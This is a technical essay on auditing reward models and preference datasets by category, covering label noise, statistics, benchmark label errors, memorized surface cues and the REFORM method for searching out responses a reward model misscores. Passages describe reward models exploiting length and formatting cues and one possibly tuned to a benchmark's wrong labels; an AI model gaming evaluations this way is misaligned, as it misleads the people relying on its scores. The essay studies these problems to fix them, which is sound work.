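Reference labels don't help when careful, informed people prefer different responses. If 75% of people prefer the same response in each pair in a category, no model can match more than 75% of individual votes on average. A perfect model would also score 75% in a category where the answers are clear but 25% of the labels are flipped. Better labels would raise this limit where labels are flipped, but not where people disagree.

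Accuracy also doesn't show whether a model predicts how divided people are. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B. One model gives A a probability of 60% and another gives it 95%. Both choose A, so both match 60% of the votes, but their average log losses are 0.67 and 1.23. For ambiguous pairs, an auditor should collect several votes per pair and compare the predicted probabilities with the vote shares.

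Some prompts have several equally good answers and many bad ones. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests these with a category called Ties, which includes the request "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the correct ones. If red scores 2.4, green 2.1 and brown 0.9, the model passes both tests. If green scores 1.2 instead, the order is still right, but the model fails the second test because red and green are 1.2 apart, while green and brown are only 0.3 apart.

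Distributional reward models predict a spread of scores instead of a single one, which gives more to compare with the votes. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) train a model that starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce a score. Repeating this many times gives a spread of scores for one response. They compared these spreads with repeated human annotations and found more separate peaks where people disagreed more. However, in the version trained on preference pairs, every chosen response gets the same artificial target score and every rejected response a target one point lower. As with other distributional models, the peaks can therefore reflect mistakes as well as differences in taste.

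### Testing a rare category

If legal questions make up 4% of the data, a random test set of 1,000 pairs contains about 40 of them. If the reward model gets 28 of the 40 right, its accuracy is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 82%. The model could be barely better than chance on legal questions or nearly as accurate as it is elsewhere.

Comparing two reward models on the same 40 pairs helps a little, because we can ignore pairs that both models get right or both get wrong. But if a new model wins on seven of the remaining pairs and loses on two, two equally accurate models would still produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time.

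The best remedy is to oversample the rare category in the test set. With 400 legal pairs and the same 70% accuracy, the interval narrows to about 65% to 74%. The auditor then has to weight each category by its real share when computing the overall average. If legal questions have a real share of 4% and accuracy on 960 other pairs is 85%, the overall figure should be 0.04 × 70% + 0.96 × 85% = 84.4%. Counting every tested pair equally would give 80.6%, because legal questions would make up 29% of the test.

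Developers can also give rare groups more weight in training. In *UNMASK*, for example, retraining the last layer of a toxic-comment classifier on groups cut to equal size raised accuracy on the worst group from 59.0% to 71.8% and lowered average accuracy from 92.6% to 91.0%. The effect may differ for preference labels, and balancing works only if the rare group's labels are good. If most labels on legal prompts are wrong, counting each one ten times will train the reward model more strongly to prefer the worse response.

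### Pooling towards the average

When more labels aren't available, an auditor can combine a category's own result with the average over all categories. The rarer the category, the more weight the average gets:

pooled accuracy = (number correct + k × average accuracy) / (number of pairs + k)

The constant k depends on how much true accuracy varies between categories. If its standard deviation is s and the average is p, a reasonable choice is k = p(1 − p)/s² − 1. For an average of 85% and a standard deviation of 8 points, k is about 19. The estimate for 28 correct out of 40 is then (28 + 16.2)/59 = 75%. For 280 out of 400, it is 71%, because the average has less weight when the sample is larger.

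Pooling makes a ranking of categories more stable, because tiny categories no longer fill the top and bottom by chance. But it makes a rare category with a serious problem look closer to normal. An auditor should use pooled figures to decide what to check first, and report the unpooled interval for any category where mistakes are dangerous.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, compare 114 models across the subsets of several benchmarks. They use pooling, which pulls the estimate of a model's ability on each subset towards its overall ability. The six dedicated reward models did better than their own average on preference benchmarks and worse on multiple-choice mathematics. The differences were mostly 0.2 to 0.5 on a scale where abilities have a standard deviation of 1. A reward model's overall ability is therefore a slightly misleading guide to how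 well it compares responses.

### Testing many categories at once

If a reward model is equally good in 50 categories and the auditor tests each at the 5% level, two or three will look significantly weak by chance. The probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, here 50, so a category needs a p-value below 0.001. This makes any false alarm unlikely but misses many real weaknesses. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the categories it flags. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest one that is no greater than 0.05 × rank / 50. That category and all those with smaller p-values count as weak.

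In an invented example, the four smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.0015, 0.0028 and 0.012, and the rest are above 0.05. The Benjamini-Hochberg cut-offs for the first four ranks are 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004, so that method selects three categories. Bonferroni uses the 0.001 cut-off for every category and selects one.

The fourth p-value, 0.012, is the chance of getting 28 or fewer right out of 40 when true accuracy is 85%. That is too high for legal questions to count as weak in a search through 50 categories. They would count as weak if the auditor had named them in advance as one of three suspect categories, perhaps because annotators disagreed about them, since Bonferroni's cut-off would then be 0.05/3 = 0.017. Measuring label quality first therefore makes the test of the reward model more sensitive, provided the auditor picks the suspects before looking at the results.

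Retesting on a fresh sample gives further protection, because a category that came last partly by bad luck will usually do better the second time. *UNMASK* uses both safeguards in its search for surface cues, applying Benjamini-Hochberg to one half of the data and then retesting the surviving cues on the other half. None of 95 candidate cues survived for the precise-instruction subset of RewardBench 2.

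### Accuracy by category on RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six categories, and its overall score is the unweighted average of the category scores. In five of the categories, the reward model chooses among four responses to each prompt, only one of which is correct, so random choice scores 25%. Prompts in the sixth category, Ties, have several correct answers.

The table's accuracy columns cover the 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list. These models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and several are language models acting as judges. The flagged labels come from Land and Bikel, who didn't analyse Ties.

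| Category | Prompts | How the correct response was chosen | Labels flagged | Median accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models had to agree | 10% | 76.2% | 67.4–87.2% |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checked the constraint | 21% | 45.0% | 35.0–66.3% |
| Mathematics | 183 | Majority vote, then a manual check | 9% | 70.5% | 61.7–89.8% |
| Safety | 450 | Written criteria and human checks | 7% | 92.2% | 88.1–96.9% |
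| Focus | 495 | Wrong responses answer an altered prompt | 10% | 94.2% | 80.5–98.4% |
| Ties | 102 | Manual check | Not analysed | 81.1% | 67.2–90.6% |

The average score doesn't show how much a model's performance varies by category. The distributional model QRM-Gemma-2-27B averages 76.7%, but it scores 95.8% on safety and only 37.2% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model used as a judge, has the highest score in mathematics and the lowest in safety and focus.

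*VERA* (2026) is a starker example of hidden underperformance. It adapts language-model judges using public judgments and Arena preferences, with no training objective for safety. The adapted judges did better than both comparison methods on five of the six subsets, but on the sixth, safety, accuracy fell from 81.4% to 50.4% for the 8-billion-parameter judge and from 81.1% to 57.3% for the 14-billion-parameter one. A 31-point fall in one of six categories lowers the unweighted average by only about 5 points, which gains in the other categories could offset. The aversion to refusals that Movva and colleagues found among Arena voters is one plausible cause, though *VERA* doesn't test it.

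Category scores help in choosing a reward model, at least for best-of-n sampling. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between a model's average benchmark score and the quality of the responses it picked from 16 candidates. Reinforcement learning results depended less on the score. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% produced similarly good language models, and some high-scoring ones did badly because they started from a different base model than the language model being trained.

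These scores are no longer the latest, but the benchmark still seems informative. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page lists it as not saturated and provides the individual responses of 188 subjects. An auditor could use those responses to compute accuracy for narrower categories than the six in the table.

RewardBench 2 has no category for language, and Malik and colleagues point to a separate benchmark, M-RewardBench, for multilingual settings. An average over languages can be as misleading as an average over topics. If a multilingual test of 1,000 pairs had the same mix of languages as HelpSteer3-Preference, about 21 pairs would be in Indonesian. If a model got 17 of them right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy in Indonesian would be 60% to 92%.

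### Errors in the benchmark's own labels

A benchmark made for testing can have wrong labels too. Land and Bikel look for them by checking whether stronger models are less likely than weaker ones to choose the recorded answer. They describe the probability that a model with ability θ chooses that answer as

c + (d − c) × sigmoid(s(θ − b))

where b is the item's difficulty, s sets how sharply the probability changes with ability, c is the probability for very weak models and d is the probability for very strong ones. They fit the formula to each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. If the second version fits better, choosing the recorded answer becomes less likely as ability rises, and the method flags the item.

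They checked the flags with GPT-5.4, which judged each one after reading arguments from models on both sides. It judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious labels to be wrong. It judged 81% of all 874 flagged items to be either wrong or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of unflagged items. These checks are not independent evidence, because a mistake shared by strong models could produce both the flag and the verdict. Among questions that experts wrote to have tempting wrong answers, the method flagged six that Land and Bikel treat as correctly labelled.

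Precise instructions, the category with the lowest scores, also has the most flags, at 23 of the 112 items analysed. One reason may be that a program can check whether a response obeys the constraint, but not whether another response serves the user better. But wrong labels probably don't explain most of the low scores. Reward models typically matched 38% of the flagged labels across the preference benchmarks. If that rate holds here, a model with 45% accuracy on all 112 items has about 47% accuracy on the unflagged ones. Even if it matched none of the flagged labels, its accuracy on the rest would be only 57%.

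The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B agreed with 78% of the flagged labels. It also has the highest RewardBench 2 average in Malik and colleagues' list, 84.1%. On precise instructions, it scored 66.3%, which is 4.4 points above the next best model. If 21% of the labels in that category are wrong, agreeing with 78% of them instead of 38% adds about 8 points to its score, more than that lead.

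Land and Bikel suggest that benchmark items may have entered the model's training data, or that its developers tuned it too closely to the benchmark. They couldn't inspect the data, so they couldn't confirm either explanation. An auditor can still use the same check, because a reward model that agrees unusually often with labels known to be wrong has probably learned how those labels were made.

### Surface cues and memorized artefacts

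A reward model can also score well by relying on features that happen to accompany the right answers, such as the apologetic refusals, headers and teacherly openings already mentioned. *UNMASK* found that length and formatting also distinguish many of the wrong responses in the focus subset of RewardBench 2, possibly because those responses answer an altered prompt. Length was associated with the labels even in Ties, a category built to avoid favouring one correct answer over another.

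*UNMASK* didn't test any reward model on these cues, so none of this shows that reward models use them. Models don't always rely on the cues in their training data, as the paper's experiments with text classifiers show. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, a classifier called BERT relied on nine of the ten cues tested, and RoBERTa relied on six. Neither relied on a cue that multiplied the odds of one label by ten.

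An auditor can test a reward model by splitting the response pairs in each category by whether a cue, such as headers, favors the correct response. For example, a model might be 92% accurate on factual pairs where the correct response has headers and 61% accurate where the wrong one has them. The auditor can then add or remove the headers without changing the words to see whether the headers themselves change the scores.

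Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for cues that reward models learn from the way a dataset was collected. They trained the same 1-billion-parameter model on 25 random subsets of PRISM and did the same for an English subset of Community Alignment. Each pair was in the training data 20 times and held out 5 times. Its memorization score is the difference between two averages:

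probability of the human choice when the pair was in training − probability when it was held out

A pair that averages 0.95 in training and 0.40 when held out would score 0.55. Verhoeven and colleagues then tried to predict these averages and scores from features of the responses and the annotators.

In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorization was which language model had written each response. The reward models had learned to favour the style of some models, and they had to memorize cases where a person chose a response from a less favoured model. In Community Alignment, pairs from people with at most secondary education had unusually high memorization scores. Almost all of these people had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Their English proficiency and choice of topics didn't differ from those of other participants.

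The reward models also used response length and compliance as cues. They predicted choices well when people preferred a longer or more compliant response, but had to memorize many of the exceptions. In PRISM, pairs with a high memorization score often had a very short preferred response, sometimes a single word. A category of prompts that call for short answers could therefore have low held-out accuracy even if every label is right.

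The reward models also memorized pairs in which one response was much better than the other. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a waste, arguing that a good model would generalize to obvious cases and memorize difficult ones. That is debatable, since the labels on close pairs are often inconsistent, and memorizing those would mean memorizing noise. In PRISM, the training objective also used the size of the preference, which could have contributed to the result. But the same pattern appeared in Community Alignment, where the models had no information about preference size.

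The analysis finds associations rather than causes, and five held-out runs give only a rough estimate for each pair, but it is still a good reason to distrust random splits. A random split puts the same language models and recruitment waves in both the training and test sets, so cues that are useless elsewhere raise test accuracy. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend holding out whole groups of users or all the responses from some language models. For an audit by category, the reference-labelled pairs should include responses from a model that didn't contribute to the training data.

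### Searching for responses the model scores wrongly

Existing pairs may not contain the responses that would expose a weakness. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, generate new ones with a method called REFORM, which uses the reward model to find its own mistakes:

1. To find good responses with low scores, REFORM starts with a language model trained to write responses that people prefer.
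2. At each step, the language model proposes its most probable next tokens. REFORM picks one that lowers the reward model's score, with an extra term meant to keep the text fluent.
3. If the finished response scores below the original rejected response, it counts as a failure.
4. To find bad responses with high scores, REFORM uses a language model trained on reversed labels and picks tokens that raise the score.
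5. The failures become new preference pairs with the intended labels, and a reward model trains on the old and new pairs together.

The REFORM experiments used HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, another safety dataset. REFORM found good responses with low scores more effectively than randomly changing the text or prompting a language model to alter particular attributes. For bad responses with high scores, it performed about as well as the other methods. The retrained reward models were on average more robust to padding, repetition, capital letters and misspellings, and they kept their accuracy on unchanged test pairs.

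REFORM has a serious limitation for suspect categories because it assumes that a language model trained on the preference data writes good responses. If annotators rewarded confident but wrong legal advice, that model will write such advice too, and REFORM will count a low score for it as a reward model failure. Retraining on pairs built from these cases would make the reward model worse.

REFORM also generates new responses only for the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, so a category the reward model fits badly may never enter the search. An auditor should instead generate responses to prompts from the suspect category and have experts judge them before anyone trains on them. Pathmanathan and Huang also suggest collecting human preferences on the responses, but they used automatic labels to save money.

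### Too few labels or bad labels

Once reference labels confirm that a reward model is weak in a category, a learning curve can help explain why. The auditor trains several reward models on increasing numbers of labels from the category, keeping the rest of the training data the same, and tests each model on the reference-labelled pairs. If accuracy is still rising at the largest number of labels, more labels should help.

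But random errors can produce a rising curve too. Flipping a fraction e of the labels reduces the average signal in each label by a factor of 1 − 2e, while the noise stays about the same. The model therefore needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to learn a weak preference equally well, which is four times as many when 25% of the labels are wrong and 25 times as many when 40% are wrong.

To separate too few labels from bad ones, the auditor can have experts relabel a fixed number of training pairs and train on those as well. In this invented example, accuracy is measured against reference labels:

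| Problem in the category | 250 labels | 500 labels | 1,000 labels | 2,000 labels | 500 relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few good labels | 64% | 70% | 75% | 79% | 70% |
| 25% random errors | 55% | 59% | 64% | 70% | 70% |
| Shared errors | 52% | 49% | 46% | 44% | 70% |

In the first row, relabelling changes nothing, so the developer should buy more labels of the same kind. In the second, 500 good labels work as well as 2,000 of the original ones, and which option is cheaper depends on what experts charge. In the third, accuracy falls as the model learns the annotators' mistake. If the auditor tested this model on ordinary held-out labels, its accuracy would rise instead, making it look as though the category needs more of the labels that are causing the harm.

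Random variation can easily hide these differences. With 400 test pairs, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of 2.3 points, and the result also depends on which 250 or 500 training pairs the auditor picked. The auditor needs several runs with different training subsets before drawing strong conclusions from a gain of 4 or 5 points.

The language model a reward model is built on can also cause a flat curve. In mathematics, Malik and colleagues found that reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct outperformed those built on two 70-billion-parameter models, with either of two preference datasets. If accuracy stays low after relabelling, the auditor should try a different starting model before paying for more labels. Outside mathematics, the choice of data mattered more. One dataset was better for safety and focus, the other for factuality, and combining them gave the best average.

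Published learning curves mostly describe whole datasets. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models on increasing amounts of four preference datasets. Accuracy on PKU-SafeRLHF's own held-out labels rose by 2.4% to 4.7% for each doubling of the data, the largest average gain of the four. More data usually made no difference to scores on the original RewardBench and sometimes lowered them. PKU-SafeRLHF was the best dataset for RewardBench's safety category at every size, and 10,000 of its pairs outperformed 140,000 from HH-RLHF. A small set of pairs that suit the category can therefore help more than a much larger set of others, but these curves don't show whether relevance or label quality made the difference.

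### Does low agreement lead to a worse reward model?

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested the effect of annotator agreement by training four reward models, each on 2,000 pairs of summaries from OpenAI's summarization dataset. One training set had the lowest agreement, one had the highest, one was a balanced mixture and one was a random sample. On 1,267 random test pairs, the model trained on low-agreement pairs was clearly the least accurate, and the one trained on the mixture was the most accurate.

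They also compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table shows Kendall rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| High agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Mixture | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
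| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The model with the highest test accuracy was much worse than the high-agreement model at recognizing summaries that matched the facts in the source, but better at recognizing coherence and relevance. Keeping only the pairs on which annotators agree therefore changes which qualities a reward model learns, and overall accuracy doesn't show the change.

Gooding and Mansoor attribute the mixture's success to learning from both easy and difficult examples. This is plausible, but the random sample should also contain both. The poor result for low-agreement examples doesn't show that annotators made mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, 22 people split evenly between two summaries that seem about equally good. The model can learn little about quality from such a pair, even if everyone labelled it carefully.

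Shen and colleagues tested errors more directly by flipping random labels at increasing rates in the same four datasets. With 30% flipped, their reward models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their highest accuracy. The lowest figure came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF. They describe the datasets as extremely robust to noise, but percentages of the highest accuracy make the loss look small because guessing already scores 50%. If a model's highest accuracy was 70%, keeping 78.9% of it would mean about 55%, only 5 points above guessing.

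Because flipping labels shrank the score gaps, it also moved the predicted probabilities towards 50%. For UltraFeedback, this reduced the average mismatch between predicted probability and accuracy from 0.183 to 0.086, so the noise corrected some of the model's overconfidence. But smaller gaps also give a weaker signal to a language model trained against these scores, which accuracy doesn't measure. The flips were spread evenly over each dataset, so the experiment can't show what happens when the same number of errors is concentrated in one category.

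Neither experiment tests whether annotator agreement in a prompt category predicts the reward model's error in that category, which is what an auditor would most like to know. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotator agreement was high on code, but the resulting reward model didn't reliably recognize correct code. Four filtered categories are far too few to settle the question, though, and the benchmark scores were for different prompts from the ones annotators labeled.

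A direct test would measure agreement on unfiltered labels in each category and compare it with the reward model's error on reference labels. Ordinary test labels would produce a relationship between the two even if none existed. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 85% in every category. By the flipped-label formula, it would score 81.5% in a category with 5% wrong labels and 67.5% in one with 25%. Agreement would then appear to predict the model's errors because it predicts errors in the test labels.

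The test would also need many categories. With only 12, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level, and sampling noise in both measurements would make a real relationship look weaker.

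## Auditing a dataset from start to finish and choosing a repair

In this invented audit, a developer has 20,000 preference pairs with one label each and wants to know what to fix before training the next reward model. The auditor sorts the pairs into five categories and takes the same measurements in each:

1. A different annotator labels 200 of the pairs, which gives agreement.
2. The original annotators label 100 of their own pairs again some weeks later, which gives repeat consistency.
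3. Reviewers draw random pairs until they have settled which response is better in 200 of them. They run tests on code, look up factual claims and apply a written policy to safety requests.
4. A reward model that didn't train on the reviewed pairs scores them. The auditor compares its choices with the recorded labels and with the reviewers' reference labels.

The reviewers look at 200 creative writing pairs but can determine the correct label for only 60, in which one response ignored an explicit request, such as a set number of lines. The label error and the last column for creative writing use only those 60 pairs.

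| Category | Pairs | Agreement | Repeat consistency | Label error | Model accuracy, recorded labels | Model accuracy, reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday advice | 9,000 | 85% | 88% | 8% | 84% | 90% |
| Creative writing | 5,000 | 62% | 91% | 5% | 66% | 80% |
| Code debugging | 3,500 | 86% | 93% | 24% | 86% | 72% |
| Borderline safety requests | 1,900 | 64% | 66% | 24% | 62% | 74% |
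| Low-resource language | 600 | 84% | 89% | 9% | 59% | 61% |

On the recorded labels, the reward model's overall accuracy is 77%, and code debugging looks like its best category.

### Reading the five patterns

The labels for everyday advice are reliable. If annotators make mistakes independently, 85% agreement implies an error rate of about 8%, which is what the reviewers found. This diagnosis would change if the 16 wrong labels were concentrated in a few subjects. For example, if seven of them were among 20 pairs about medicine or law, those subjects would have an error rate of 35% and need their own category.

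Creative writing has the lowest agreement, but people nearly always repeat their own choices, so most of the disagreement is about taste. The 66% match with recorded labels is better than it looks, because the highest achievable match is about 75% when annotators agree 62% of the time. The diagnosis would be wrong if annotators were consistent only because they used a shortcut, such as always picking the longer poem. The auditor can check for this by measuring how well length alone predicts each annotator's choices. The diagnosis would also be wrong if clearer prompts raised agreement, since that would mean the prompts were the problem.

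Annotators share an error on the code labels. If their errors were independent, their 86% agreement would imply an error rate of about 8%, a third of what the reviewers found. The reward model has learned part of the shared error, which is why it does much better on recorded labels than on reference labels. Faulty tests could produce the same pattern. If corrected tests showed that 32 of the 48 overturned labels were right, the error rate would drop to 8% and match the rate implied by the agreement. If the guidelines called for rewarding readable code, the developer should change them.

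The safety labels have the same error rate for a different reason. Annotators contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other, and independent errors at a rate of 24% would produce almost exactly the 64% agreement in the table. The likely cause is that nobody told annotators when a partial answer is better than a refusal. But with 100 repeats, the 95% interval for repeat consistency is 56% to 75%, so there could still be some stable differences between annotators. If two reviewers applying the policy often reached opposite verdicts, the reference labels would be too subjective to establish the 24% error rate. If a clear rule didn't raise repeat consistency, the auditor should suspect inattention or pairs whose responses are nearly the same.

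In the low-resource language, the labels are about as good as those for everyday advice, but the reward model is right on only 61% of pairs (95% interval 54% to 67%). Holding out 200 pairs left about 400 for training, so the obvious explanation is too few labels. If accuracy stays flat as the developer adds labels, the underlying language model probably handles the language poorly. The 9% figure is also less certain than it looks if the annotators and reviewers come from the same small community and tend to miss the same errors.

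### Dividing a relabelling budget

Suppose the developer can pay for 3,000 expert labels. Creative writing gets none of them, because an expert's taste isn't a correction of anyone else's. Each of the other four categories gets a minimum of m labels, and the rest of the budget follows size and uncertainty:

n_c = m + (B − 4m) × N_c s_c / Σ N s, where s_c = √(e_c(1 − e_c))

Here B is the total budget, N_c is the number of pairs in category c and e_c is its measured error rate. Setting m = 200 leaves 2,200 labels to distribute with the formula after the minimums.

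| Category | N × s | Expert labels | Wrong labels they should find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday advice | 2,442 | 1,292 | 103 |
| Code debugging | 1,495 | 868 | 208 |
| Borderline safety requests | 811 | 563 | 135 |
| Low-resource language | 172 | 277 | 25 |

Statisticians call the second part of the formula Neyman allocation. It gives the most precise estimate of the overall error rate, so it assigns the most labels to the biggest category, which here needs no repair. This makes it a poor way to choose which labels to fix, even though it works well for measurement. Moving 1,000 expert labels from everyday advice to code would correct about 160 more mistakes. A sensible developer would use the formula for the measurement budget and spend the rest where each dollar corrects the most labels.

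Two adjustments are often worth making. If expert labels cost more in some categories than in others, each category's N × s should be divided by the square root of its cost per label. If a category is more common in use than in the dataset, N should reflect its share of use. For example, if the low-resource language makes up 12% of the prompts the finished model will receive, instead of 3%, its allocation rises from 277 pairs to about 500. That is most of the pairs it has, so it would be better to buy new ones.

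Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give a budgeting recipe in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, for which they built 40 million preference pairs by combining human and AI labelling. They split the cost by stage instead of by category, with example prices of $0.50 per human label, $0.05 per language-model label guided by human examples and $0.01 per automatic consistency check. Their worked example doesn't quite add up, because 50,000 human labels cost $25,000 and 500,000 guided labels cost another $25,000, which leaves nothing in the $50,000 budget for the several million automatic checks they also include.

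### Matching the repair to the cause

| Cause | Repair | Where it applies here | Sign that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few labels | More pairs from the same kind of annotator | Low-resource language | Accuracy on reference labels rises with each batch |
| Shared errors | Expert labels, or tests | Code debugging | Fewer wrong labels among new unanimous pairs |
| Annotators don't know what to reward | Clearer instructions, then new labels | Borderline safety requests | Repeat consistency rises |
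| The developer has to set a policy | Written rules that decide the label | Refusals of dangerous requests | Two people applying the rules agree |
| Differences of taste | Soft labels | Creative writing | Predicted probabilities match vote shares |
| Nothing to choose between the responses | Exclusion | Any category | The audit report gives the count for each category |

A soft label records the share of people who chose a response. If a share q chose A and the model gives A a probability of p, the loss is

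−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is smallest when p equals q. Single labels train the model towards the same probability on average if there are enough similar pairs, so soft labels mainly reduce the luck involved in who happened to label what. They do require several votes per pair, and they're the wrong repair for the code category, where 90% of people may choose the broken program.

Written rules replace people's preferences with a decision, as swapping the LMArena labels on refusals did, and the developer should say so.

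### Correcting the loss when relabelling costs too much

A developer can also leave the labels alone and adjust the training loss for an assumed error rate. *PORT* (2026) groups the existing remedies for noisy preferences into label smoothing, filtering and reweighting. Label smoothing treats every label as slightly uncertain. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) points out that smoothing still leaves the loss biased, and proposes one whose average over random flips equals the loss on clean labels. If labels flip with probability ε, the corrected loss is

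[(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded label − ε × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε)

At the safety category's 24% error rate, the two weights are 1.46 and −0.46. At 45% they are 5.5 and −4.5, so a few labels can greatly change the result. At 50% the formula divides by zero.

Wang and colleagues, whose corrected loss needs only a guess at the error rate, use a different form:

−log[(exp(Δ) + a) / (exp(Δ) + 1)], where a = η/(1 − η)

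Δ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, and η is the guessed label error rate. When a label contradicts the model by 2 points (Δ = −2), setting η to 24% cuts the label's push on the scores from 0.88 to 0.18. With η at that setting, the push shrinks towards zero as the contradiction grows.

This suits the safety category, where errors look random. It would do harm in the code category, where the reward model has confidently learned the annotators' mistake. An expert's correct label then looks like noise, and the loss gives it little weight. If a developer mixes in expert labels, those pairs should use a = 0.

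Using one error rate for every category would also distort creative writing, because Wang and colleagues assume that one response in each pair is truly better. With η at 24%, the best-fitting model predicts a 69:31 split when taste is really split 60:40, and unanimous agreement when the real split is 76:24. The corrected loss therefore needs a separate rate for each category, set to zero where people differ only in taste.

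One flip rate per category is enough if flips are random. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) shows that swapping the order of responses turns two unequal flip rates into a single one. The reference labels give a rough estimate of this rate. For example, 48 wrong labels out of 200 are compatible with a rate anywhere from 19% to 30%.

Like Xu and colleagues, Pan and colleagues estimate a separate rate for every sample. *CleanRM* calibrates these rates against its small clean set in four steps:

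1. A small model guesses the flip rates μ and ν for each noisy sample, where μ is the chance that a true 1 became a 0 and ν the reverse.
2. The method converts the recorded label r into an estimate of the true one, (r − ν)/(1 − μ − ν).
3. It measures how expensive it is to match the samples and their estimated labels with the clean set, where a match costs less if the texts are similar and the labels are close.
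4. It adjusts the guesses to lower that cost, then trains the reward model with the corrected loss.

With both rates at 24%, step 2 turns a recorded 1 into 1.46 and a recorded 0 into −0.46. Neither is a possible label, but the corrected values average out correctly over many samples. The clean set has to cover the weak categories, and a random 200 of the 20,000 pairs would include only about six in the low-resource language.

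Pan and colleagues' example of noise looks much more like a difference of taste. One response gives practical help and the other offers empathy. Annotators who prefer empathy count as noisy if the true preference is for practical help.

Some categories may not need correction. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) argues from theory that standard training tolerates wrong labels when the data are tightly clustered and well separated, and recommends a noise-aware method when they aren't. Borderline safety requests probably don't meet this condition, since the responses often differ by only a sentence or two.

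### Sending pairs to people or to AI

Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, tested whether some pairs benefit more from a human label than others. They collected human and GPT-4 labels for the roughly 10,000 pairs in MultiPref, then trained reward models on different mixtures of the two. They fitted a regression to predict each reward model's score on RewardBench from the number of human-labelled pairs with particular properties, such as a long prompt or two similar responses. They could then simulate many mixtures and choose the one with the highest predicted score without training a reward model on each.

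The best mixture of human and AI labels scored 7–13% higher on RewardBench than either alone. In *Hybrid preferences*, a blog post about the work, Miranda (2024) says that a mixture with about 37% human labels was enough to beat the fully human version of MultiPref. Prompts of moderate complexity or moderate safety concern gained the most from human labels. Miranda suggests that easy prompts may not need human labels, while the hardest prompts may be at least as difficult for people as for the model.

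The 7–13% gain is probably somewhat high, because the method chose mixtures for their predicted score on the same benchmark. When the reward models picked the best of several responses on other benchmarks, the gain was 2–3%. The AI annotator was GPT-4, and a stronger one might change which prompts need human labels. The finding still suggests that, in the invented audit, borderline safety requests are good candidates for human labels, provided the annotators get a rule to apply. Code that most annotators misjudge seems a poor candidate unless the annotators are experts or have tests to run.

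For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues compared four ways of labelling the same pairs. The percentages show how often each matched the original human labels.

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

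The table measures how well each method reproduces one team's labeling procedure, which may or may not be the correct one, so it doesn't show that AI with human guidance labels more accurately than people do. The original labels came from annotators who had language-model notes on what a good answer needs, a search engine, and permission to consult language models. People without those tools score lower partly because the tools shaped the labels used for scoring. The last method has a further advantage because its examples come from the same set of human labels it's scored against.

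The figures in every row are also inflated because annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded any they couldn't decide. I expect lower figures on a category like creative writing, where the reviewers in the invented audit could decide fewer than a third of the pairs.

A training experiment is better evidence that the aids help. Liu and colleagues started with a reward model whose average benchmark score was 71.0 and added human-curated data made in three ways. The score rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, by 1.1 with the language-model notes, and by 3.2 with the full procedure, which included search and other tools. Reward models trained on the three underlying subsets had already differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the first two results are hard to tell apart, but the third is clearly larger. Liu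 and colleagues don't break the results down by prompt category.

### How filtering removes the categories that need attention

Dropping pairs on which annotators disagree is an easy and popular repair. Suppose the developer in the invented audit collects three labels per pair and keeps only the pairs with unanimous labels. If agreement is p_o, the share of pairs kept is (3p_o − 1)/2.

| Category | Pairs before | Pairs kept | Share of dataset before | Share after |
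|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday advice | 9,000 | 6,975 | 45.0% | 52.8% |
| Creative writing | 5,000 | 2,150 | 25.0% | 16.3% |
| Code debugging | 3,500 | 2,765 | 17.5% | 20.9% |
| Borderline safety requests | 1,900 | 874 | 9.5% | 6.6% |
| Low-resource language | 600 | 456 | 3.0% | 3.4% |

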